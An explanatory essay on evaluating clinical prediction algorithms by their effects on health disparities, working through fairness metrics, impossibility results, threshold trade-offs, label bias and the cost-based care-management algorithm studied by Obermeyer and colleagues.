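# Judging health algorithms by their effect on health disparities

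## What does it mean to judge a health algorithm by its effects?

A health algorithm is a rule that turns data about patients into guidance about their care. In *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models*, Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues (2025) count even an age cut-off for mammograms as an algorithm, along with SCORE2, a formula that estimates a European patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, and machine-learning systems that check retinal scans for diabetic eye disease. In each case, somebody acts on the output. For example, a clinic invites one woman for screening and not another, or a care programme with 200 places takes the 200 patients with the highest scores. An *algorithm-guided intervention* is an action that a health system offers or withholds partly because of an algorithm's output.

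Health disparities are differences in health or care between social groups, and an algorithm can widen or narrow them. The usual check compares how well the model performs in each group, for example whether it identifies as large a share of the sick patients among Black people as among white people, and whether its risk estimates are accurate for both. This kind of comparison is a *model-level fairness metric*, and it needs only the model's inputs, its predictions and the recorded outcomes. An *impact-based evaluation* instead estimates how using the algorithm changes outcomes in each group, compared with a stated alternative.

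### One patient, from need to outcome

Take a woman of 61 with heart failure who goes home after a week in hospital. The hospital has a model that predicts which patients will be back within 30 days, and a nurse telephones those at high risk to ask about their weight, their breathing and their tablets. (The woman is invented, but readmission is a standard target for such models.)

A patient's access to care affects her health record before a model uses it. Levesque, Harris and Russell (2013), in *Patient-centred access to health care*, describe access as a series of opportunities to notice a need, look for care, reach it and use it. A woman with swollen ankles, for example, has to recognise that she should see a doctor and then find one who will see her. Her record will contain data only from the visits she makes. Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, note that patients on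 low incomes have more missing measurements in their records, partly because they have less access to care.

The developers then need a recorded outcome for the model to predict, called the *label*. Here it is a return to the same hospital within 30 days. The nurse, though, cares whether the woman's heart is failing again. If she gets worse but stays at home because she can't take time off work, she gets the same label as a patient who recovered. Labels can be much poorer measures of health need than this one. A widely used American care programme, for example, used health spending as its label.

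The model gives her a predicted risk of 24%. The hospital offers the intervention to patients who score above its *threshold* of 20%, so her name goes on the nurse's list. The nurse may still not ring. Gao and colleagues describe clinicians who disregard a system after too many false alarms, and others who trust one even when it contradicts what they know. If the nurse does ring, the woman may not pick up, or may be unable to do what the nurse suggests. *Inequalities in the uptake of, adherence to and effectiveness of behavioural weight management interventions*, a protocol for a review of weight-loss programmes, separates the stages at which inequalities can arise once a service exists: some groups take it up less, some find it harder to stick to, and some get less out of it. The direction of these inequalities can't be assumed in advance. The same protocol cites British research in which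 people in deprived circumstances seemed more likely to get into such programmes.

Whether the woman ends up well or back on the ward, her outcome becomes data for the next version of the model. Chakradeo and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which biased decisions affect both care and the records developers use to build later algorithms.

The whole chain is need, contact with care, recorded data, label, prediction, threshold, offer, uptake and outcome. A model-level metric uses only the middle of it, from the recorded data to the threshold. Need and contact with care affect the metric but can't be recovered from it, and the offer, uptake and outcome don't enter into it at all. If two hospitals test the same model on the same old records, they get the same fairness results, even if one has a nurse who calls every flagged patient and the other has no nurse. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020),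 in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, criticized group fairness metrics for leaving out both inequities in how the data arose and the intervention that a prediction triggers.

### What the fairness metrics compare

The metrics are easiest to learn from counts. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives an example whose numbers can also be used for the nurse's list. Of 100 patients in group A, 20 return to hospital and 80 do not.

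| Group A | Returned | Did not return | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 64 | 68 |
| All | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The first column gives the model's *sensitivity*, the share of people with the outcome whom it flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The second gives the *false positive rate*, the share of people without the outcome whom it flags (16 of 80, or 20%). *Equalised odds* holds when both rates are the same in every group. The top row gives the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged patients who returned (16 of 32, or 50%). *Predictive parity* holds when this value is the same in every group. *Demographic parity* holds when the model flags the same share of patients in every group, here 32%, regardless of their outcomes.

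*Calibration* applies to the score rather than the flag. A score is calibrated if about 20 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% return, and likewise for every other predicted risk. As a fairness criterion, calibration has to hold within each group.

Gao and colleagues count more than two dozen proposed definitions of fairness, though most of the group metrics are variations on these. They find that demographic parity is uncommon in health work because many conditions really are more common in one group, such as multiple sclerosis, which is more common in women.

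In a second group, B, 30 out of 100 patients return. The model can have the same error rates in both groups, or its flag can indicate the same chance of return in both.

| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same meaning of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who return | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Flagged patients who return | 50% | 63% | 50% |
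| Unflagged patients who return | about 6% | about 10% | about 6% |
| Share flagged | 32% | 38% | 54% |

The reason is in the size of the pools. Group B has more future returners for the model to find and fewer other people to flag by mistake, so with equal error rates a larger part of B's flagged list turns out to be right. To pull that part back down to 50%, the model has to flag many more people in B who will stay well. If $p$ is the share of patients who return, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

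$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With $s$ and $f$ fixed, the rate among flagged patients rises with $p$ unless $f$ is zero. Keeping the rate among unflagged patients equal as well requires $s$ to be 1, and a model with $f = 0$ and $s = 1$ makes no mistakes.

Calibration also conflicts with equalised odds when outcome rates differ, unless prediction is perfect. In a calibrated model, the average score in a group equals the group's outcome rate. Suppose that future returners have the same average score $x$ in both groups, and everyone else has the same average score $y$. Then $0.2 = 0.2x + 0.8y$ in group A and $0.3 = 0.3x + 0.7y$ in group B. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $x - y = 1$, so every returner must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved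 the general version and showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal outcome rates or nearly perfect prediction. When outcome rates differ, demographic parity conflicts with calibration, because the average scores must differ too. It also conflicts with equalised odds unless $s$ equals $f$, which would mean that a flag carried no information.

The best-known dispute over this concerned COMPAS, a risk score that American judges see when making decisions about defendants. In 2016, as *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk, and the developer replied that the score was calibrated. Both claims were correct. More broadly, the paper proves that a model can pass every criterion on any finite checklist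 and still fail another, as long as the two groups' data differ at all. Passing every possible criterion is a very demanding standard, since many differences between groups would trouble nobody, but the result does rule out the hope that one more metric will settle the matter.

Paulus and Kent would limit fairness criteria to "polar" decisions, where every patient would prefer to be at the same end of the scale, such as who gets a transplant or which calls a nurse has time to make. When a patient and her doctor are weighing the benefits and harms of a drug for her alone, both want an accurate estimate. Paulus and Kent acknowledge that biased data can still make that estimate worse for some groups than for others.

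### The rival question

An impact-based evaluation compares the groups' outcomes under the algorithm with their outcomes under a stated *comparator*, which is what the hospital would do without the algorithm. The hospital might leave the choice to clinicians, use an older score, phone everyone or phone no one.

Each patient has two potential outcomes, one if she gets the call and one if she does not. The *treatment effect* is the difference between them. Only one outcome happens, so evaluators have to estimate the other from similar patients.

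Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, write this as $Y = W\,Y^1 + (1-W)\,Y^0$, where $W$ is 1 for people who get the intervention and 0 for everyone else. If a rule gives the intervention to a share $w(X)$ of the people with record $X$, and chance alone decides among people with the same record, the average outcome in group $a$ is

$$E[Y^0 \mid A=a] + E[\,w(X)\,(Y^1 - Y^0) \mid A=a\,]$$

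The first term is how the group would fare if nobody got the intervention, and the second is what the rule adds. When evaluators compare two rules, the first term cancels. The difference then depends on which people get the intervention under one rule but not the other, and how much it does for them. Sensitivity and calibration are not in the formula, although they affect who ends up on the list.

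An example with invented numbers shows the difference. As before, the model has equal error rates in groups A and B. We also assume a call that the patient answers prevents a quarter of the returns that would otherwise happen.

| What the hospital does | Returns per 100 in A | Returns per 100 in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings nobody | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Rings flagged patients, and all answer | 16 | 24 | 8 |
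| Rings flagged patients, and only a third in B answer | 16 | 28 | 12 |
| Rings everybody, and all answer | 15 | 22.5 | 7.5 |

The model satisfies equalised odds in both the second and third rows. Compared with ringing nobody, the gap shrinks by two percentage points in the second row and grows by two in the third. B's rate is one and a half times A's in every row except the third. The change in the gap also depends on the comparator. If the hospital used to ring everybody, introducing the model widens the gap slightly even when all the flagged patients answer, though it requires 70 calls instead of 200.

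A model that fails equalised odds may narrow the gap more than one that passes. Suppose the hospital flags patients in group B as in the last column of the earlier table, with a false positive rate of 39%. If everyone answers, 27 future returners in B get a call instead of 24, and the gap falls to just over 7 points. This requires 16 extra calls.

Kasy and Abebe give a general reason for such divergences. They distinguish what the decision-maker wants to predict from the outcome that matters to the person affected, and fairness metrics concern the first. If an organisation could predict its own target perfectly and pursued only that target, its decisions would satisfy predictive parity by definition, however unequal the results. A hospital that cared only about readmissions could satisfy predictive parity and leave a gap in survival unchanged. The metrics also don't account for inequality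 that exists outside the algorithm, which unequal treatment might reduce, or for inequality within each group.

Judging a model by its accuracy and judging it by its effects sometimes lead to the same conclusion. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe a setting in which accurate prediction serves every group because people at higher risk benefit more from the treatment and there is no limit on how many can have it. They still hold that fairness depends on what the intervention does to outcomes where people use the model, and is not a property of the model itself.

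One practical objection to judging algorithms by their effects is that effects are hard to know. An analyst can quickly compute sensitivity by group from old records, but estimating treatment effects requires an experiment or a set of assumptions. Paulus and Kent make a similar point about causal definitions of fairness. They consider these definitions the most rigorous, but nobody can check them in observational data without assumptions that can't be verified.

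### Where the idea came from

Public health had an outcome-based view of inequality before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare* (2021) dates wider recognition of healthcare disparities to the early 2000s, when reports by the US Surgeon General documented racial and ethnic differences in tobacco use and in access to mental health care. Mhasawade, Zhao and Chunara (2020) brought that tradition to computer scientists in *Machine Learning in Population and Public Health*. They define health equity as minimising avoidable disparities in health and its determinants between groups with different levels of power, wealth or prestige. By that definition, a hospital's model is one of many influences on health, alongside income and housing, and people's health is the outcome to measure.

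Researchers in clinical prediction came to a similar view around 2020, partly because training models to meet fairness criteria had disappointing results. In a 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues trained models on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic, and penalised them for violating group fairness criteria. Penalties that pushed the groups' predictions closer together made the models worse within groups almost everywhere. Among the exceptions was a readmission model in one database, which a demographic parity penalty made better at ranking Black patients by risk. The effects on other fairness measures varied from one combination to the next. The researchers concluded that the value of algorithmic fairness lay in what an algorithm-guided intervention does to individuals, groups and existing power structures.

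Economists supplied much of the formal framework. Kasy and Abebe, writing in the same year, borrowed potential outcomes from causal inference and ways of weighing one person's gain against another's from the theory of taxation. They also asked who gets to choose an algorithm's objective. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan later went further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". His main examples are hiring, criminal justice and welfare, so evidence from medicine is needed to judge how far his argument holds there.

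Judging a health algorithm by its effects requires answering several questions. What does a difference in accuracy between groups mean if the data are sound, and what if they are not? When does the same prediction help one group more than another? Which gap should count, and who should decide? Can a hospital estimate a model's effect before switching it on, and measure that effect afterwards? What has happened to patients where health systems changed their algorithms to improve equity? What are fairness metrics still useful for?

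## Why can equal accuracy across groups mislead even when the data are sound?

Even a model that gives every patient exactly the right risk will usually make mistakes at different rates in different groups. Sensitivity and the other error rates depend partly on the model and partly on the spread of risk within each group. To see the effect of the spread alone, assume for now that every label is correct. (In health data many are not, which brings further problems.)

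Suppose doctors offer a preventive drug to anyone whose risk of an illness is at least 10%. Groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In both groups, half the people have a risk of 5%. The other half have a risk of 20% in A and 12% in B. The model predicts every risk correctly, so the doctors treat the higher-risk half of each group. The table shows what would happen to these people without the drug.

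| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People treated | 500 | 500 |
| Treated people who would fall ill | 100 | 60 |
| Untreated people who fall ill | 25 | 25 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 46% | 48% |
| Share of treated people who would fall ill | 20% | 12% |

The doctors miss 25 people in each group, and all 50 had the same 5% risk. Group B's sensitivity is lower because fewer of its higher-risk people fall ill, so the same 25 misses are a larger share of its total. An auditor with only the percentages might wrongly conclude that the model is worse at finding future patients in group B.

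### Whom would the doctors have to treat or refuse?

To raise B's sensitivity to 80%, the doctors would have to treat eight more of the people in B who will fall ill. Everyone still untreated in B has a 5% risk, and the doctors can't tell who will fall ill, so they would have to treat 160 more people. People in A with the same risk would still go untreated. The doctors could instead lower A's sensitivity to 71% by refusing the drug to 59 people with a 20% risk, about 12 of whom would fall ill.

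A threshold implies a judgement about how these gains and losses compare. In the framework of Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, let $b$ be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise fall ill, and $c$ the burden of treating anyone at all. Treating a person with risk $r$ is worthwhile when $r\,b > c$, or

$$r > \frac{c}{b}$$

A threshold of 10% therefore means that the benefit is worth ten times the burden. Treating the 160 people in B imposes 160 burdens for a benefit worth 80 burdens. Not treating the 59 people in A spares them 59 burdens, but they lose a benefit worth about 118. Both ways of equalising sensitivity leave one group worse off on average without helping the other.

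Moving the common threshold doesn't help either, because sensitivity here is equal across groups only when the doctors treat everyone or no one.

Equalising the share of treated people who would fall ill has an even stranger result. Nobody in B has a risk above 12%, so the share in A has to fall from 20% to 12%. To achieve this, doctors would have to treat eight low-risk people in A for every seven high-risk ones.

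The overall rate of illness is higher in A, but the problem would remain even if the two groups had the same rate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) illustrates this with two hypothetical populations that have the same average risk but different shares of people above a threshold. Similarly, if everyone in a third group had a risk of 12.5%, which is A's average, the doctors would treat all of them, so both the sensitivity and the false positive rate would be 100%.

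Error rates can change even when no decision changes. Suppose a clinic registers another 1,000 people from group B, each with a risk of 1%, and the doctors treat none of them. Group B's false positive rate falls from 48% to 23% because the clinic now has many more healthy people from that group. Sensitivity for group B also falls, to 63%.

### The case against equal error rates

Economists and statisticians call this the problem of *inframarginality*. Whether doctors hold two groups to the same standard depends on what happens to people at the margin, close to the threshold, but error rates are averages that also include people far from it.

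The problem first came up in research on human discrimination. An "outcome test" compares how often decisions turn out well in each group. For example, if minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally well-qualified minority applicants. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, showed that repayment rates can differ without any discrimination if the groups' risks differ. They developed a test that estimates the decision thresholds and the spread of risk together, applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test could mislead in practice. The outcome test would also mislead in the drug example. Because 20% of treated people in A would fall ill and only 12% in B, it would suggest that the doctors require a higher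 risk in A before they treat, even though they use a 10% threshold for both groups.

Corbett-Davies and Goel extended this into a general argument about algorithms. They propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applying one threshold to everyone. If the benefits and burdens are the same for everyone, this gives each person the best decision that the available information allows. It also generally produces unequal error rates across groups.

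A later, longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, gives a medical example based on about 15,000 American adults in a national health survey. About 11% of Asian Americans have diabetes, compared with 9% of white Americans. If doctors offer a blood test to anyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. The false positive rates, meaning the share of people without diabetes who are tested, are 79% and 67%. To test 75% of both groups, doctors would need a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a worthwhile test, and some white patients would have a test that wasn't worthwhile.

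*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) analyses missed cases in a similar way, using 18,000 people from the same survey. At the 1.5% threshold, doctors would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Making both rates 0.7% would require thresholds of 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

These examples show harm in both groups, but the harm to each person is small. Setting the threshold at 1.5% implies that catching a case is worth about 67 times the burden of a test. On that basis, an Asian patient with a 2% risk who goes untested loses, on average, a net benefit equal to a third of the burden of one blood test. The loss is greater when equalising means moving a threshold far from where it should be, as with the people in group A whose risk was twice the threshold.

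The longer paper also proves that, for almost every set of continuous risk distributions, the best decision policy violates both demographic parity and equality of false positive rates. Exceptions exist, but a slight change in either group's risks eliminates them. For instance, the drug example satisfies demographic parity only because exactly half of each group is above the threshold.

A model can also achieve equal error rates by getting worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel studied defendants in Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They measured how well a model ranked people with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their model had an AUC of 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet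 a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. They then blurred the Black defendants' scores by grouping low-risk people with high-risk people and giving them all the average score. The false positive rates became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, at which point mostly chance determined which Black defendants a judge would detain.

Calibration doesn't rule out bad decisions either. Suppose the drug model used only a person's group. It would give everyone in A a score of 12.5% and everyone in B a score of 8.5%. Both scores would be perfectly calibrated, but the doctors would treat everybody in A and nobody in B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this failure to redlining, in which banks refused loans to creditworthy people because of their neighbourhood.

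The argument for a single threshold holds only if the treatment brings the same benefits and burdens to everyone with the same outcome, there is enough of it for everyone who qualifies, and one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Many health programmes fail at least one of these conditions. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues accept that a policymaker with limited places may reasonably give some weight to who gets them, but deny that the usual fairness criteria are a good way to do so. They simulated a million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them, and imposed five fairness definitions based on causal reasoning. For each definition, another policy would have admitted both a better-prepared class and more students from the disadvantaged group. The simulation shows that such losses are possible, but it covers only admissions, so a transplant programme would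 need its own calculation.

### What can the best possible model keep equal?

Which measures stay equal across groups depends on how the groups differ. Pfohl and colleagues analyzed this in 2025 for the best possible model, which gives each patient's true probability of the outcome given the model's inputs. They represent the ways groups can differ as causal graphs, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences.

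In *covariate shift* and *outcome shift*, the causal arrow runs from the patient's record to the outcome, as when smoking and high blood pressure lead to a stroke. In *label shift* and *presentation shift*, it runs from the outcome to the record, as when pneumonia causes a shadow on an X-ray. A two-headed arrow links group membership to the record or the outcome and represents unmeasured influences that vary between groups. The researchers don't treat group membership itself as a cause of the record or the outcome.

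| How the groups differ | What the best model guarantees if it ignores group | What it guarantees if it uses group |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: different mix of records, same risk for the same record | The same score means the same risk | The same score means the same risk |
| Outcome shift: same mix of records, different risk for the same record | Neither | The same score means the same risk |
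| Label shift: different rates of illness, same signs of illness | Equal error rates | The same score means the same risk |
| Presentation shift: same rate of illness, different signs of illness | Neither | The same score means the same risk |

The drug example is a case of covariate shift if people with the same record have the same risk in both groups. Outcome shift would occur if two groups of equal size had identical records, but the true risk was 8% in one and 16% in the other because of something missing from the records. A model that ignores group membership would predict a 12% risk for everyone. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, they would treat the 8% group unnecessarily. A model that uses group membership would avoid this, but its error rates would differ between the groups.

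Label shift is the only one of these settings that guarantees equal error rates. If ill people show the same signs in both groups, and so do well people, any model that uses only those signs will flag the same share of ill people in each group, and the same share of well people. In the nurse's example, the model had equal error rates for this reason, but about 6% of unflagged patients in group A returned to hospital, compared with about 10% in group B. If the model also used group membership, it would give these patients different scores in each group. With a threshold of 8%, the nurse would then ring everyone in B, and sensitivity would be 80% in A and 100% in B. The model would do worse on a fairness audit even though it had improved.

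In each of the settings, the best model may perform unequally across groups on at least one measure. Collecting more data won't change this, because the result already assumes perfect prediction.

Pfohl and colleagues checked these results with simulations, which generally matched the theory. In each setting, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. Including group membership as an input improved a model's predictions except under covariate shift or when the group could already be nearly determined from the records. Sensitivity often rose while specificity (the share of well people the model does not flag) fell, or the reverse. An auditor who looked at only one of these measures could have mistaken a better model for a worse one.

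They also used survey data from California, with about 950,000 people for predicting income and 730,000 for predicting who had public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the other recorded characteristics generally didn't explain the gaps in performance. For income, adding race and ethnicity helped less, and the other characteristics explained more of the gaps. Nobody knows the true causal graph for these data, so the results can't confirm the theory as the simulations do, but they show that two models with the same groups can have performance gaps for different reasons.

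To separate such reasons, Pfohl and colleagues propose a weighted evaluation. It compares a group's result with the result that the whole population would have if it had the same mix of patients as that group. The analyst chooses a variable $V$ to hold fixed, such as the record, the outcome or the score. Each person in the population then counts in proportion to $P(A=a \mid V)$, the chance that someone with their value of $V$ belongs to group $a$. If $m$ is the measure of performance, $R$ the score and $Y$ the outcome, the remaining gap is

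$$T_a = E[m(R,Y) \mid A=a] - E_w[m(R,Y)]$$

where $E_w$ is the weighted average over the population. If $T_a$ is zero, the group's different mix of $V$ accounts for its different performance.

In the drug example, let $V$ be risk. Matching group B means counting people with a 5% risk as half, people with a 12% risk in full, and people with a 20% risk not at all. The weighted sensitivity is 71%, the same as B's, so the gap disappears. But this is a weak test because only B has people with a 12% risk, so the method is partly comparing B with itself. Pfohl and colleagues point out that when records almost separate the groups, holding the record fixed will seem to explain the gap whatever its cause.

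A bad model can also pass the weighted evaluation. Suppose a model doesn't use group as an input and makes errors on a scan result that is much more common in B. It makes the same errors for everyone with that result, so $T_a$ is zero when the analyst holds the record fixed, even though most of the people harmed are in B. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using the weighted evaluation alongside the ordinary comparison. They also warn that neither is reliable without further assumptions if the dataset doesn't represent the patients the hospital will use the model on. If both a person's group and their outcome affect whether they get into the dataset, the same score from even the best model for those data may correspond to different risks for different groups in the wider population.

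### What happens when developers force error rates to match?

In a 2020 study, Pfohl and colleagues tested six kinds of fairness penalty at ten strengths, using records from about 199,000 hospital patients at Stanford, 8.1 million insured Americans and 26,000 intensive-care patients. As they increased the penalties for unequal error rates, performance fell steadily in every group, with few exceptions, and the models generally became less well calibrated. Some penalties did not reduce the differences they were meant to reduce. In the Stanford readmission model, one penalty was meant to shrink the difference between men's and women's scores among patients who were readmitted, but at its greatest strength the difference was slightly larger than with no penalty.

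The 2025 theory helps explain this. If the best model has unequal error rates, penalizing that inequality leads to a worse model.

The consequences for treatment are clearer when a guideline sets the threshold. American cardiology guidelines from 2019 base decisions about cholesterol-lowering statins on a person's predicted risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Above 7.5%, doctors and patients consider a moderate- or high-intensity statin, and above 20% a high-intensity one. The thresholds come from trials and mark the risks above which the expected benefits outweigh the side effects.

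Researchers used data from six cohort studies to test equalised odds against these guidelines. The 25,619 participants were aged 40 to 79, had no history of heart attack or stroke and weren't taking statins. The researchers compared an ordinary model, a version recalibrated separately for Black women, Black men, other women and other men, and a version penalised for unequal error rates at the two thresholds. They then estimated the actual risk of people whose score was exactly at each threshold.

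| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20% |
| Penalised for unequal error rates | 4.2% | 44% |

With the penalised model, a doctor following the guideline would start discussing statins with people whose risk was only about 4%, and wouldn't give the high-risk advice until the risk was around 44% (95% interval 33% to 54%). The penalty did make false positive rates at the lower threshold more similar across the four groups, cutting their standard deviation from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.827 to 0.822, so checking it would not have revealed the problem.

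Recalibrating by group improved the scores at 7.5% for all four groups, though it widened the differences in missed cases. Recalibration worked less well at 20%. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the estimated actual risk went from about 17% to about 27%, but the interval was wide and the researchers had only 2,562 people for recalibration. The study provides good evidence for checking calibration at the thresholds doctors use, but weaker evidence for always recalibrating. It also relies on the guideline's assumption that one threshold balances benefit and harm correctly in every group.

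### Are unequal error rates still a useful warning?

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) accepts that unequal error rates aren't unfair in themselves, but argues that they give "important reasons to suspect that unfairness exists". She favours the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a measure. She objects to predictive parity because it concerns what to believe about a person, whereas questions of fairness are usually about how to act.

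In the drug example, her ratio is 16 to 1 in group A and 17.6 to 1 in group B, so comparing the groups would raise a mild false alarm. But the comparison would also flag the model that gave everyone their group's average, which is perfectly calibrated but has a sensitivity of 100% in group A and zero in group B.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates give no reason to lower the threshold for a group with a lower rate of the outcome, because a threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. But it does count some miscalibration as unfair. If a score overstates risk for Black defendants, a judge who applies one cut-off to everyone in effect detains them at a lower actual risk than white defendants. This is a reason to investigate a gap in error rates before trying to close it, since the cause may be a difference in risk or a hidden difference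 in standards.

A gap in error rates between groups is more informative for some tasks than for others. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider error rates useful for auditing speech recognition, where leading systems made twice as many mistakes with Black speakers as with white speakers. Nobody would expect Black speakers to be so much harder to transcribe, and the likely cause was too few recordings of them in the training data. A hospital buying dictation software could use the same comparison, but it is less informative for a diabetes risk model because the groups' actual risks differ.

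Even in risk models, an accuracy gap can point to a problem that developers can fix. Before Pfohl and colleagues added any penalties in 2020, their Stanford readmission model had an AUC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. Its average predictions were within a percentage point of the observed rates in all three groups, so a simple calibration check would have found little wrong. A demographic parity penalty raised the AUC for Black patients to 0.69, which suggests that the original model hadn't been making the best use of their records. The evidence is thin, since the test data would have included only about 45 readmissions of Black patients. But a developer who dismissed the original gap as a result of differences in risk between groups would have had no reason to look for a better model.

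## What do fairness metrics miss when the data mismeasure health?

Most fairness metrics treat recorded outcomes as correct, but health records miss some illness and may miss more of it in one group than in another. Error in the recorded outcome, or label, that differs between groups is called *label bias*. It can make a model look equally good for two groups even when the model leaves many more sick people without help in one of them.

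Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 20% of each group needs a care programme. The records show this need for 90% of those who have it in A, but only 60% in B. In both groups, a model flags 80% of recorded cases, 30% of unrecorded cases and 10% of the people who don't need the programme.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 200 | 200 |
| People whose need is on record | 180 | 120 |
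| Recorded cases flagged | 144 | 96 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 6 of 20 | 24 of 80 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 75% | 60% |
| People in need whom the model misses | 50 | 80 |

An auditor who has only the records can't calculate the true sensitivity. Let $c$ be the share of people in need whose need is on record, and suppose the model flags a share $s_1$ of recorded cases and $s_0$ of unrecorded ones. Then

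$$\text{true sensitivity} = c\,s_1 + (1-c)\,s_0$$

The auditor can work out $s_1$ from the records, but not $c$ or $s_0$.

Other metrics could push the auditor in the wrong direction. Of the people the model flags, 65% in A and 60% in B are truly in need, but the recorded rates are 63% and 48%. In B, 24 of the 104 apparent false alarms are people whose need was not recorded, so the model seems to flag too many people there. If the hospital raised B's threshold to equalize the recorded rates, it would miss even more of the need in B.

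Calculating more metrics wouldn't help. Two other groups, in which 18% and 12% of people need the programme and the records are complete, could have the same records and flags as A and B. The true sensitivity would be 80% in both of these groups. Every metric computed from the records would be identical in the two situations, so the auditor needs information from outside the records to tell them apart.

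### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing support and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use software to help choose patients. Health systems applied one widely used algorithm, from the company Optum, to about 100 million people, according to KFF Health News in *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019).

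Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied such an algorithm using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. Its inputs included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put patients who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

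The researchers checked the scores against spending and then against health.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Spending the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was roughly calibrated for Black and white patients as a prediction of spending, but not as a measure of illness. At the cut-off for automatic referral, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than white patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

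Both results can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients had about $1,800 less in medical spending a year. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, and higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including poverty, which makes it harder to get to appointments even with insurance, and poorer relationships with doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor. Whatever the causes, predicting spending more accurately would not have removed the bias.

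Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine interviewed in Stanford HAI's *When Algorithmic Fairness Fixes Fail* (2020), blames the way the health system used the algorithm. In his view, the algorithm predicted costs without bias, and the unfairness came from treating predicted cost as need. This describes the mechanism well, but the algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, so choosing cost as the label was also a design flaw.

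To see how much the bias affected referrals, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically referred patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. We shouldn't expect a real algorithm to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual illness in the year the algorithm was trying to predict.

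Their experiments with new labels are a better guide to what a developer could do. They trained three models that differed only in their label and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Spending on emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
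| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total spending to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share. It also found more of the illness, though less of the spending.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the inputs and training method the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

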